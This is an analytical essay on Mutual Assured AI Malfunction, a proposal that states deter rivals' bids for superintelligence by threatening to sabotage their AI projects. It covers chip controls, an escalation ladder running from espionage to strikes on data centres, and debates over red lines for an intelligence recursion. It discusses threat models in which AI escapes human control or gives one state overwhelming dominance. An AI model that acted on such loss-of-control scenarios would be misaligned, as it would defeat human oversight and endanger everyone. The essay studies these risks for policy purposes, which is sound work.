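# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction as a deterrent to states outside AI agreements

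## The 2025 proposal and the ideas behind it

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a condition in which each state expects rivals to sabotage its AI project if it makes a bid for dominance. The idea addresses a standing problem in the international governance of AI, which is that a treaty limiting AI binds only the states that sign it. A state that refuses to join could go on building the systems that the others have given up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals could restrain such a state, without a treaty, by threatening to disable its most dangerous AI projects. They paired this threat with controls on the specialised chips that AI runs on.

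Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, when the paper appeared in March 2025, and he still does. Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, became chief executive of the rocket company Relativity Space that month. Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. He moved to Meta in June 2025 and leads its AI work. The three write as strategists for the West, and one of their stated aims is to keep it at the forefront of AI.

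### Deterrence and its nuclear model

Deterring a state means discouraging it from an act by shaping what it expects to happen if it goes ahead. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. A well-defended border, for example, discourages invasion because the invader would probably not get through. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm whether or not the act succeeds, as when a state promises to bomb an invader's cities however the fighting at the border goes. In both cases, the other side must know the red line, which is the act that will bring the response, whether it is announced or implied. It must also believe that the threat is real and that holding back will spare it, since a state that expects to be attacked anyway has no reason to hold back.

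Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is deterrence by punishment at its most extreme. Neither nuclear power strikes first, because the victim could still retaliate with devastating force. This works only if enough of the victim's weapons survive the first strike. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of them. The remaining 100 could still ruin the attacker's cities, so the attack makes no sense. Nuclear powers put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers so that some would survive such an attack.

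The same arithmetic explains why missile defence alarmed strategists. A system able to stop 100 warheads would be of little use against the full 1,000, but it could stop the retaliation of a country that had just lost nine tenths of its arsenal. A country with such a system might think it could survive striking first. The other side, fearing this, would build more missiles or feel pressure to fire early in a crisis. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union therefore accepted tight limits on such defences (two sites each, cut to one in 1974, with at most 100 interceptors per site) and deliberately left themselves vulnerable to each other's retaliation. The United States withdrew in 2002. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from this history that mutual vulnerability has to be maintained, and they want a similar understanding that states will not fortify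 giant data centres. The precedent is slightly awkward because it was a treaty, and their scheme is meant to work without treaties.

MAIM is modelled on MAD but relies mainly on denial. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses "maiming attack" for any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project, from covert sabotage to a military strike. Such an attack would make the project fail without destroying the country behind it. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, whereas a maiming attack has to come before the rival's AI is finished. That makes it preventive, since it uses force against a rival that has not attacked, to stop it from gaining a future capability. As evidence that states think this way, the paper notes that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.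 Neither attack took place, so the two cases are evidence that the temptation can be strong, but not that states would act on it.

### What a rival's superintelligence would threaten

Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, one state's pursuit of it would endanger the others in two ways.

The state might keep control of its AI and gain a strategic monopoly, with so much power that even nuclear-armed rivals could no longer resist it. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes this from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could, for instance, wreck an enemy's infrastructure with an AI-built cyberweapon but would still have to fear that enemy's nuclear missiles. The paper's suggested routes to a full monopoly all threaten the surviving arsenal on which MAD depends: sensors that expose submarines, AI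 that locates every mobile launcher, or a missile defence that stops whatever is left. It presents these as possibilities and doesn't estimate their probabilities. It also acknowledges that even if a superintelligence designed a missile shield, the country's existing industry might limit how fast it could be built, which would give rivals some time before the shield was ready.

Alternatively, the state might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, including the country that built it. Either outcome gives a rival reason to act, so the rival does not need to work out which is coming. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives only brief attention to a third possibility, that a state keeps control and uses its advantage with restraint. It argues that no superpower would accept so large a disadvantage and stake its survival on another's goodwill.

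Both dangers become more acute with an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which many AIs design the next generation of AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a single AI that does world-class AI research at about 100 times human pace. With 10,000 copies, its owner would have, on paper, the working capacity of a million top researchers. Progress would not speed up a millionfold, because ideas have to be tested in experiments and experiments need compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. But even a tenfold overall speedup, which the paper offers as a supposition and not a forecast, would put a decade of AI development into one year. The argument does not depend on the exact figure: at a fivefold speedup the decade would take two years, which is still quick by the standards of diplomacy or weapons procurement. If the process did not soon level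 off, it could become what the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people start such a recursion at full speed. They argue that safeguards for present systems are only partly reliable, and that developers cannot rehearse the later stages on a large scale without risking loss of control. These are good reasons for worry, but they do not establish a measured probability. They also argue that competition increases the danger, because officials who see defeat as the alternative might accept a risk of 10% or more. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times that. Critics of MAIM doubt that outsiders could notice a recursion in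 time.

### The strategies the authors reject

Three other strategies were in circulation when the paper appeared. The hands-off strategy would place no restrictions on AI developers, chip sales or the release of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI. Its supporters fear that rules would let China win, and they believe AI helps defenders more than attackers. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that AI helps attackers more where the stakes are highest. An engineered pathogen spreads faster than anyone can develop a cure. Power and water systems often run software that nobody has patched for years, and defenders have to close every hole to stop an attacker who needs only one.

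A voluntary moratorium would halt AI development, either at once or when tests reveal a hazardous capability such as hacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* objects that militaries want exactly those capabilities, and that if the two sides couldn't verify a halt, each would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. On this view, the problem isn't limited to states that refuse to sign, because any signatory might secretly break the agreement. The objection has force against a pause that nobody checks or enforces, but less against a treaty with inspections and a credible threat behind it. The paper itself suggests that states could use the threat of maiming attacks to demand inspections.

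The monopoly strategy would concentrate advanced AI in one project. One version is an international consortium. Another, with more support in Washington, is a "Manhattan Project", which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended to Congress. It would gather chips and researchers under government direction to reach superintelligence first. Hendrycks and colleagues picture a desert compound that satellites could easily observe and missiles could reach, where a large fraction of the top researchers would necessarily be Chinese nationals. They argue that China would not wait for the project to succeed or escape control, so a programme meant to keep the United States safe would invite an attack.

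The plan in the 2025 proposal, called the Multipolar Strategy, has three parts. Deterrence combines MAIM with an escalation ladder, which lists responses from the mildest to the most severe. Nonproliferation keeps AI chips and weaponisable AI away from "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states). Competitiveness means building a country's own strength, above all by making AI chips domestically so that it does not depend on Taiwan.

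Deterrence is aimed at great powers and nonproliferation at terrorist groups. A great power has data centres to lose and leaders who can weigh that loss, so a threat can restrain it. A terrorist group may have no such assets and may not care about threats, so the remedy is to keep chips out of its hands. *Superintelligence Strategy* also presents the two policies as mutually supporting, since MAIM, like MAD, would work only while dangerous capabilities stay with rational actors. Among states outside AI agreements, a large one faces sabotage and a small pariah state goes without chips. A middle-sized state that buys its chips lawfully and signs no agreement fits neither description well. It would presumably fall under deterrence, since the threat applies to any state that bids for dominance.

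### Controlling chips like enriched uranium

The proposal for chips compares them to fissile material. Enriched uranium is a good point of control because a bomb requires it, few can make it, and inspectors can count it. AI chips share these features. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute that goes into a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. Only a few companies can produce advanced chips, and inspectors can count them because they are physical objects in known buildings, unlike algorithms and data, which spread easily. The comparison is weaker after training, because a finished model's weights can be copied. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also propose security for weights and safeguards within AI systems. They aim to keep weights from well-funded terrorists but consider it implausible to protect them from a superpower's spies.

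The proposed controls on chips begin with licensing. A seller of high-end chips would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any intended transfer. Firms with a good record could earn exemptions if they reported every resale or relocation. The records would form an inventory of each chip's location, which inspectors would check in person. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras could confirm that the chips remain in place, and satellite images could reveal undeclared data centres. Officials would also verify the disposal of obsolete chips to keep them from returning to the market.

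Unlike uranium, chips can be designed to report their location. In a location check, servers at known places exchange signals with the chip and measure the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that returns within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a chip in the wrong country cannot easily pass for one near the server. Several servers together can narrow the position to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. Under remote authorisation, the chip also needs a fresh cryptographic signature at regular intervals and stops working without one, much as an owner can remotely disable a stolen iPhone. "Superintelligence Strategy" also describes chips that connect only to an approved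 list of other chips, which would hinder anyone assembling a large cluster in secret. According to the paper, updates to firmware, the code closest to the hardware, could deliver much of this without a redesign, and the measures are expected to reduce smuggling but not end it.

### Chip controls in late 2026

American practice includes parts of this scheme. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*), but since January 2026 officials have considered sales of somewhat older chips case by case. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of these older chips from the chip designers Nvidia and AMD for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a congressional report cited in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions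 needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that the head of the responsible bureau pressed staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. US approvals cover nearly twice that number, but approved chips may not be delivered. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

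In third countries, Chinese companies could also rent chips that they could not buy. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against this practice. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. BIS (2026) uses the term "super intelligence" chips for AI chips in general. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Hendrycks and colleagues' hypothetical case of smuggling was a Singapore facility that reroutes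 licensed chips to China. US authorities are now investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, over similar suspicions.

The November rule moved away from the proposal in another respect by rescinding most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing framework for advanced chips and put controls on some model weights. That framework was the closest thing in American regulation to the universal licensing that the proposal recommended, but the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

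Location checks have been proposed in a bill that is not yet law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Either location signals or "periodic" on-site audits would satisfy the bill. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, rightly points out that an owner who knows when the auditors are due can move chips out beforehand.

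The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him that of course they could track the chips, according to an interview relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. On 3 December, while Congress was considering the bill for the annual defence act, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a slate of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said two weeks earlier that the proper restrictions were already in place.

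American practice thus comes closest to the proposal on licensing and falls well short on tracking, since the law does not yet require exported chips to report their location or renew an authorisation. Hendrycks and colleagues also direct chip controls mainly at terrorists and pariah states and rely on deterrence for China, although their smuggling example involves chips bound for China, whereas Washington uses the controls chiefly to hold back China's AI. They hoped that careful American tracking would encourage Beijing to guard its own chips, much as the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse, but China has little reason to cooperate with controls designed to keep it behind.

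## The authors' case for deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not set out their argument as a list, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A state that alone possesses superintelligence threatens its rivals' survival, whether it keeps control of the system or loses it.
2. Rivals will recognise the danger before the system is finished.
3. They have the means to disable the project.
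4. A state that wants a monopoly must therefore expect sabotage, and so it holds back.

None of these steps involves a treaty. They concern what states want, know and can do, so they apply equally to states that have signed an agreement and states that have not. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* adds that the threat of an attack might be enough to deter states without one ever taking place.

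The claim that a state expecting sabotage would hold back needs more support. Such a state might carry on because it thinks it can absorb the damage or deter the attacker. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats the leading state's decision to back down as a separate premise. Delaney assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China considers sabotage. He estimates a roughly 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he estimates a 60% chance that its attacks delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he estimates a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risking a world war. The chance that all three hold is therefore about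 25%.

These figures are one analyst's judgements. Raising each by ten percentage points would change the estimate to 39%, and lowering each by ten would change it to 15%. The estimate also describes a crisis better than successful deterrence, because Delaney's 60% for China counts only delays that attacks cause. If Washington foresaw the attacks and never raced, MAIM would have worked without any Chinese attack. Delaney does note that a government expecting to back down might do best not to race visibly in the first place.

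### The escalation ladder

The threatened response escalates in steps. A state can begin with espionage, which does no damage but lets it learn how far its rival has got. It can then turn to covert sabotage, using insiders or hackers to spoil a project so that the finished AI performs poorly. If that fails, it can launch overt cyberattacks, and after those it can strike data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes would probably be unnecessary. The final step is broader hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. Delaney's list of possible Chinese attacks extends to nuclear detonations, and he thinks the likelihood falls greatly as the severity rises.

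At the top of the authors' ladder, the threat extends beyond the AI project, and deterrence by denial becomes deterrence by punishment. The authors thus keep punishment in reserve in case denial doesn't work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, points out this shift from denial to punishment in *Refining MAIM* (2025).

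Starting with a mild attack shows that the attacker is serious, gives the rival time to back down, and lets the attacker learn whether it needs anything stronger. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argue that this escalation ladder would be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence regardless of the consequences. If rivals reserve their most severe threats for an intelligence recursion, the state has a reason to choose slower and less dangerous methods. Hendrycks and Khoja count MAIM as useful even if it only slows the race or makes it safer. That is a much lower bar than in the March 2025 paper, which aimed for a stalemate that would postpone superintelligence.

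### Why the authors think hardening fails

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state that tried to escape the threat by hardening its project would fail. They say present defences cannot protect a data centre above ground from the fastest missiles. They estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long as an ordinary build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The owner would also have to cool an enormous computer underground and replace its chips as they aged. The site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees, and rivals could sabotage it during the years of construction.

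The delay is a stronger objection than the expense. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, so a cost of hundreds of billions would not by itself rule out a national project. Years of delay could defeat a bid for dominance, because a rival building above ground would finish first. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more generally that protecting a project would make it much less competitive. They add that a state that hardened its project while refusing inspections would reveal its intentions and give others grounds for a stronger response.

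A state can also protect its AI projects without burying them. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any maiming attack, hardens its projects and conceals their progress. In a comment beneath the essay, Khoja called the threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and accepted it as a plausible but destabilising option. The estimates for underground construction do not apply to such a threat, because a government can make it within hours.

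### A default that needs maintenance

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the "default" because they think the conditions for it already exist. Frontier AI depends on a few huge data centres full of scarce hardware, and the companies that own them protect their secrets poorly. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks even when little is at stake, because that is their job. On this view, states don't have to build or negotiate the deterrent, but they do have to recognise the situation they share, since a threat cannot restrain leaders who don't understand it. Wildeford and Delaney observe that MAIM is not yet widely understood.

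The authors nevertheless propose several measures to keep the arrangement stable. States should make their escalation ladders clear, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They should put large data centres in remote places, where a strike would kill fewer people, and not harden them against attack. Inspections would help states tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI. A state could move its data centres or publish its escalation ladder alone, but a ban on hardening and a system of inspections would be close to an agreement.

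Hendrycks and Khoja later distinguished minimal forms of MAIM, which need no new treaties, from more stable forms, which include verification and enforcement. They described the default as "unstructured preemption", which their measures would turn into steadier deterrence, and said MAIM need last only some years, until states can move to something they can verify. States are therefore tempted to sabotage by default, but have yet to do the work that would make deterrence stable.

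A state that refuses a treaty will probably refuse inspections too, so at first the minimal and less stable form of MAIM restrains it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat itself can push reluctant states to cooperate. If so, deterrence could lead to a treaty as well as substitute for one.

Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper left it unclear whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. Khoja agreed in his comment that the paper could have been clearer, and distinguished two claims. The descriptive claim is that states can already watch and cripple any AI project that needs vast, centralised compute, and have reason to cripple a rival's project if the rival pulls far ahead or seems likely to lose control. The normative claim is that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability as technology changes, for instance if AI comes to need less compute or smaller sites.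 He thinks a state could impose some of the necessary conditions alone, by threatening any large underground data centre, but that other conditions require consent.

Someone who accepts the prediction that China would attack American data centres might still reject the advice and conclude that the United States should protect them better. Delaney suggests that the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would improve the chances of making superintelligence safe, and how one values a future shared with China compared with one that the United States dominates. Evidence that data centres are easy to hit doesn't answer any of these questions.

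### Three kinds of hold-out state

The argument is strongest when the state to be deterred is a great power. It has large projects to lose, and its rivals have the spies, hackers and missiles to reach them. Those rivals need not be leaders in AI. Russia's AI industry is weak, and Delaney thinks this may give it more reason than China to sabotage others, because it cannot otherwise compete. By the same logic, a state that gave up frontier AI under a treaty could still threaten one that stayed out. But a great power can retaliate, in the last resort with nuclear weapons, which makes threats of the most severe attacks less believable. Hendrycks and Khoja also warn that a country like Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

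A middle power with large data centres is less able to retaliate, so a threat against it is easier to believe. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That precedent fits a middle power better than it fits China, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But the vulnerability is hardly mutual, because a middle power could do little to stop an American or Chinese project. It would have to restrain itself without being able to enforce the same restraint on others. Its data centres might also serve foreign customers. If they ran American companies' services, a Chinese strike would damage American interests and could draw the United States in. Chip suppliers could take the milder step of refusing to sell to the country.

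A weak state without advanced chips has no project to sabotage, and the authors rely on chip controls to keep it that way. Deterrence is harder if a weak state steals a finished model. A maiming attack on the original developer would come too late to prevent the theft, although the thief would still need compute to run the model on a large scale. If the thief were North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, strikes on the computers it used would also carry a nuclear risk.

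Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, proposed a different way to deal with hold-outs in a 2023 article for TIME magazine, which called for an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. If a country outside the agreement broke the halt, member states should, in words that MIRI quotes, "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They would be using force to protect a rule that many states had adopted. MAIM has no members and no common rule, and each state judges for itself when a rival has become too dangerous. Rivals would therefore sabotage a signatory that secretly made a bid for dominance but leave alone a hold-out with modest projects. Signing an agreement protects a state only if the state also convinces rivals of its restraint, for example by admitting inspectors.

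Miles Brundage, formerly a policy lead at OpenAI, explains why the rule matters in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He would allow a coalition to threaten security action in extreme cases, but he distinguishes this from preemptive strikes because the coalition would be enforcing well-defined safety standards. A state facing such a coalition knows what it must do to avoid such action, whereas under the minimal form of MAIM it has to guess what each of its rivals will tolerate.

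### Would superintelligence bring dominance?

The political scientist James Fearon rejects the military half of the first premise in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues. He uses "artificial general intelligence" broadly enough to include superintelligence. He argues that a state could escape nuclear deterrence only by destroying a rival's arsenal in one strike or stopping nearly every weapon that survived, and that advanced AI is unlikely to make either possible.

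A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. If success required 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37%. The defender could reduce that chance further with decoys and random movements, and could disconnect its command systems from outside networks to keep hackers out.

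Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country that could not get its missiles through would look for other ways to deliver its weapons. He notes that American missile defence seems to have encouraged Russia to develop a nuclear-powered torpedo. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon infers that even an enormous AI-driven economic boom would not allow one nuclear power to conquer another. He compares a crisis between two such powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can prevail over the side with the better army.

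Fearon's argument is a strong answer to the more dramatic accounts of strategic monopoly, but it does not refute all of the premise. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that become threats in their own right, so he does not address loss of control. A hold-out without nuclear weapons would get no reassurance from his argument. He also accepts that AI might improve the odds of a successful first strike against today's forces, and that the speed and quality of the other side's response would depend on its politics and organisations. If recursive AI development moved fast enough, that response might come too late.

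Leaders might also act on a mistaken fear. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, even if they are wrong. If Fearon were right but China's leaders did not believe it, China might still attack. MAIM's prediction could then prove correct, but the attack would have prevented a danger that did not exist.

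Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country would get far enough ahead to dominate. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States, and AI was advancing without sudden jumps. China could also keep up by stealing a leading model's weights, even if its own industry fell behind. A small lead would give neither side much reason for sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into a large gap in capability. At a tenfold speedup, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. Khoja adds in a comment that theft narrows the gap and so arguably counts as a maiming attack. But a single theft would not keep a rival level for long if the leader replaced its models every few weeks, and Delaney points out that China's shortage of compute might leave it behind even with the same models. The reply is sound, but it depends on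 the recursion greatly speeding up research and on the leader starting it well before its rivals can. If both countries began within weeks of each other, even a tenfold speedup would leave a gap of only months of ordinary progress.

A state with overwhelming power might still decline to use it. Delaney notes that subduing China could reduce US trade, divert resources from American growth and, if some Chinese warheads survived, endanger American cities. He does not expect this to reassure Beijing, because the usual pressures that make states keep their promises would no longer work on a country so far ahead. As a safeguard, he suggests that the United States could instruct its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build an AI without that rule, though he suspects Washington would be reluctant to accept such a strict limit.

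### Official reactions by late 2026

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group allied with Hendrycks's organisation, has urged policymakers to carry out the strategy, but its lobbying is not a sign of official support. American policy overlaps with the proposal on chip controls, but a government can restrict chip sales without accepting any part of MAIM. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that members of Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July 2026 that would let federal authorities halt AI models. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further and proposed halting AI development altogether, as Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*. Both proposals reflect the same concern about dangerous AI as MAIM, but they would stop domestic projects and don't indicate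 support for or opposition to threatening foreign ones with sabotage.

China's minister of state security wrote in September 2026 that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, according to *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky 2026). This is some evidence that senior Chinese officials see American AI as a security threat. But for Beijing to resort to sabotage, it would have to believe that American superintelligence would end China's standing as a great power, which is a much larger fear than one about power grids and networks.

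## The objection that rivals could neither see the danger in time nor stop it

MAIM depends on rivals noticing a dangerous AI project while there is still time to disable it, and on their having the means to do so. David Abecassis, a researcher at MIRI, questioned both in April 2025. Drawing on studies of deterrence such as Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, he listed seven conditions for a successful threat:

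1. The other state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. It credibly has the means to carry out the threat.
5. It credibly has the will to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the other state stands to gain.
7. The other state's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

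A state that cannot recognise a recursion or stop one cannot make a useful threat, however willing it is to fight. The conditions on red lines and capability therefore come before those on motive. Abecassis considers MAIM's main weakness to be the lack of a clear red line that outsiders can monitor.

### A line that states can approach by degrees

Hendrycks's example of a red line is an intelligence recursion run by thousands of AIs. A state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing. China could pressure Taiwan this way, with closer patrols one year and the seizure of an islet the next, without launching the invasion that might bring in the United States. With AI, the small steps could happen without any such plan, because companies automate their research gradually for ordinary commercial reasons. A rival that tolerated AI doing 60%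 of the work in spring would struggle to explain why 70% in autumn justified sabotage.

The last step is also short. In nuclear diplomacy, "breakout" is the move from permitted enrichment to enough material for a bomb, and inspectors want it to take long enough for others to react. A company with thousands of AI agents writing ordinary software could reassign them to AI research overnight, using the same chips in the same buildings. Satellite images would show nothing new. Abecassis doubts that any monitoring could be precise enough, or any response quick enough, to deal with such a short breakout.

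Moving the line back to the abilities that make a recursion possible creates other difficulties. A model trained to be the best programmer will probably also be better at AI research, so the line would cover commercial products that Hendrycks and colleagues want to leave alone. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a model can gain abilities after training from new tools and further tuning. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge these abilities from indirect evidence. Abecassis would therefore move the line much further back, to making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. That would be easier to monitor, but it would delay some of AI's benefits and turn MAIM into a way of preventing advanced AI altogether.

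Hendrycks and Khoja defend the recursion as a red line by arguing that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time to act. If the time turns out to be shorter, they would use inspections to enforce earlier red lines with wider margins. Even months could leave little time. If progress sped up tenfold, the state running the recursion would make two and a half years of ordinary progress while a rival spent three months confirming its suspicions.

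Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. Laws that require "reasonable" conduct also constrain people without defining the term exactly. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would not work, and they expect continuing talks between governments to make a vague line more precise.

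The comparisons fit only partly, because an ambiguous line is easier to tolerate when the act itself is clear. Everyone would know that a power grid had failed, and a court hears evidence about conduct before ruling on it. A state that suspected a recursion would be unsure what was happening and whether it crossed the line, and would have no judge to settle either question.

### Thresholds in late 2026

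OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 79% success rate at checking training runs but only 25% at coding for inference, the process of running finished models. These results are well short of a recursion, but it would be hard to tell exactly when one had begun. If a rival set its red line at 90% of such tasks, OpenAI might pass it in one kind of work years before another, and the measure would still leave out projects that take a person weeks.

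Anthropic has set its own threshold, and it is already unclear whether the company has crossed it. Its safety policy sets the threshold at "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", meaning that capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that automation plausibly explains the difference. Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI capabilities, and was interpreting a METR report that she did not help write.

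METR's investigators, who had deep access to Anthropic, estimated that its AI was advancing roughly twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what it added up to. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version, to avoid helping competitors. A foreign spy would probably see no more than METR did, and so would struggle to estimate the pace more precisely.

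A single agreed number might make a better red line. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, taken before the later stages of training. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is about 10. Better models have lower perplexity. Labs would adopt common limits, and each would promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

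Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December by publishing his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone would encourage labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

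The size of this loophole is uncertain. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among models with published weights, capabilities at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall. If leading private models behaved the same way, which Ivanov does not assume, a perfectly enforced cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

The more serious problem for MAIM is that developers do the measuring. A developer measures perplexity by testing its own model, so a rival would need an honest report from the developer, an inspector or a stolen copy of the weights to learn the result. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also reports how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates compute, and it plans to admit independent evaluators.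 These are voluntary offers from American companies that say they want shared limits, and a hold-out state has little reason to make similar ones.

### Watching from abroad

States would have to rely on spies to track a rival's progress. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that this faces four obstacles. One is that chips and data centres, which spies can count, are poor proxies for progress, because better algorithms can make up for missing hardware. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. It cost considerably less than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure. The case shows that governments can misjudge a rival's efficiency, although the developer released the model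 publicly and was hardly making a secret bid for dominance. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds newer support for Arnold's point, quoting a METR staff member who thinks more efficient use of compute accounts for a very large part of the current acceleration.

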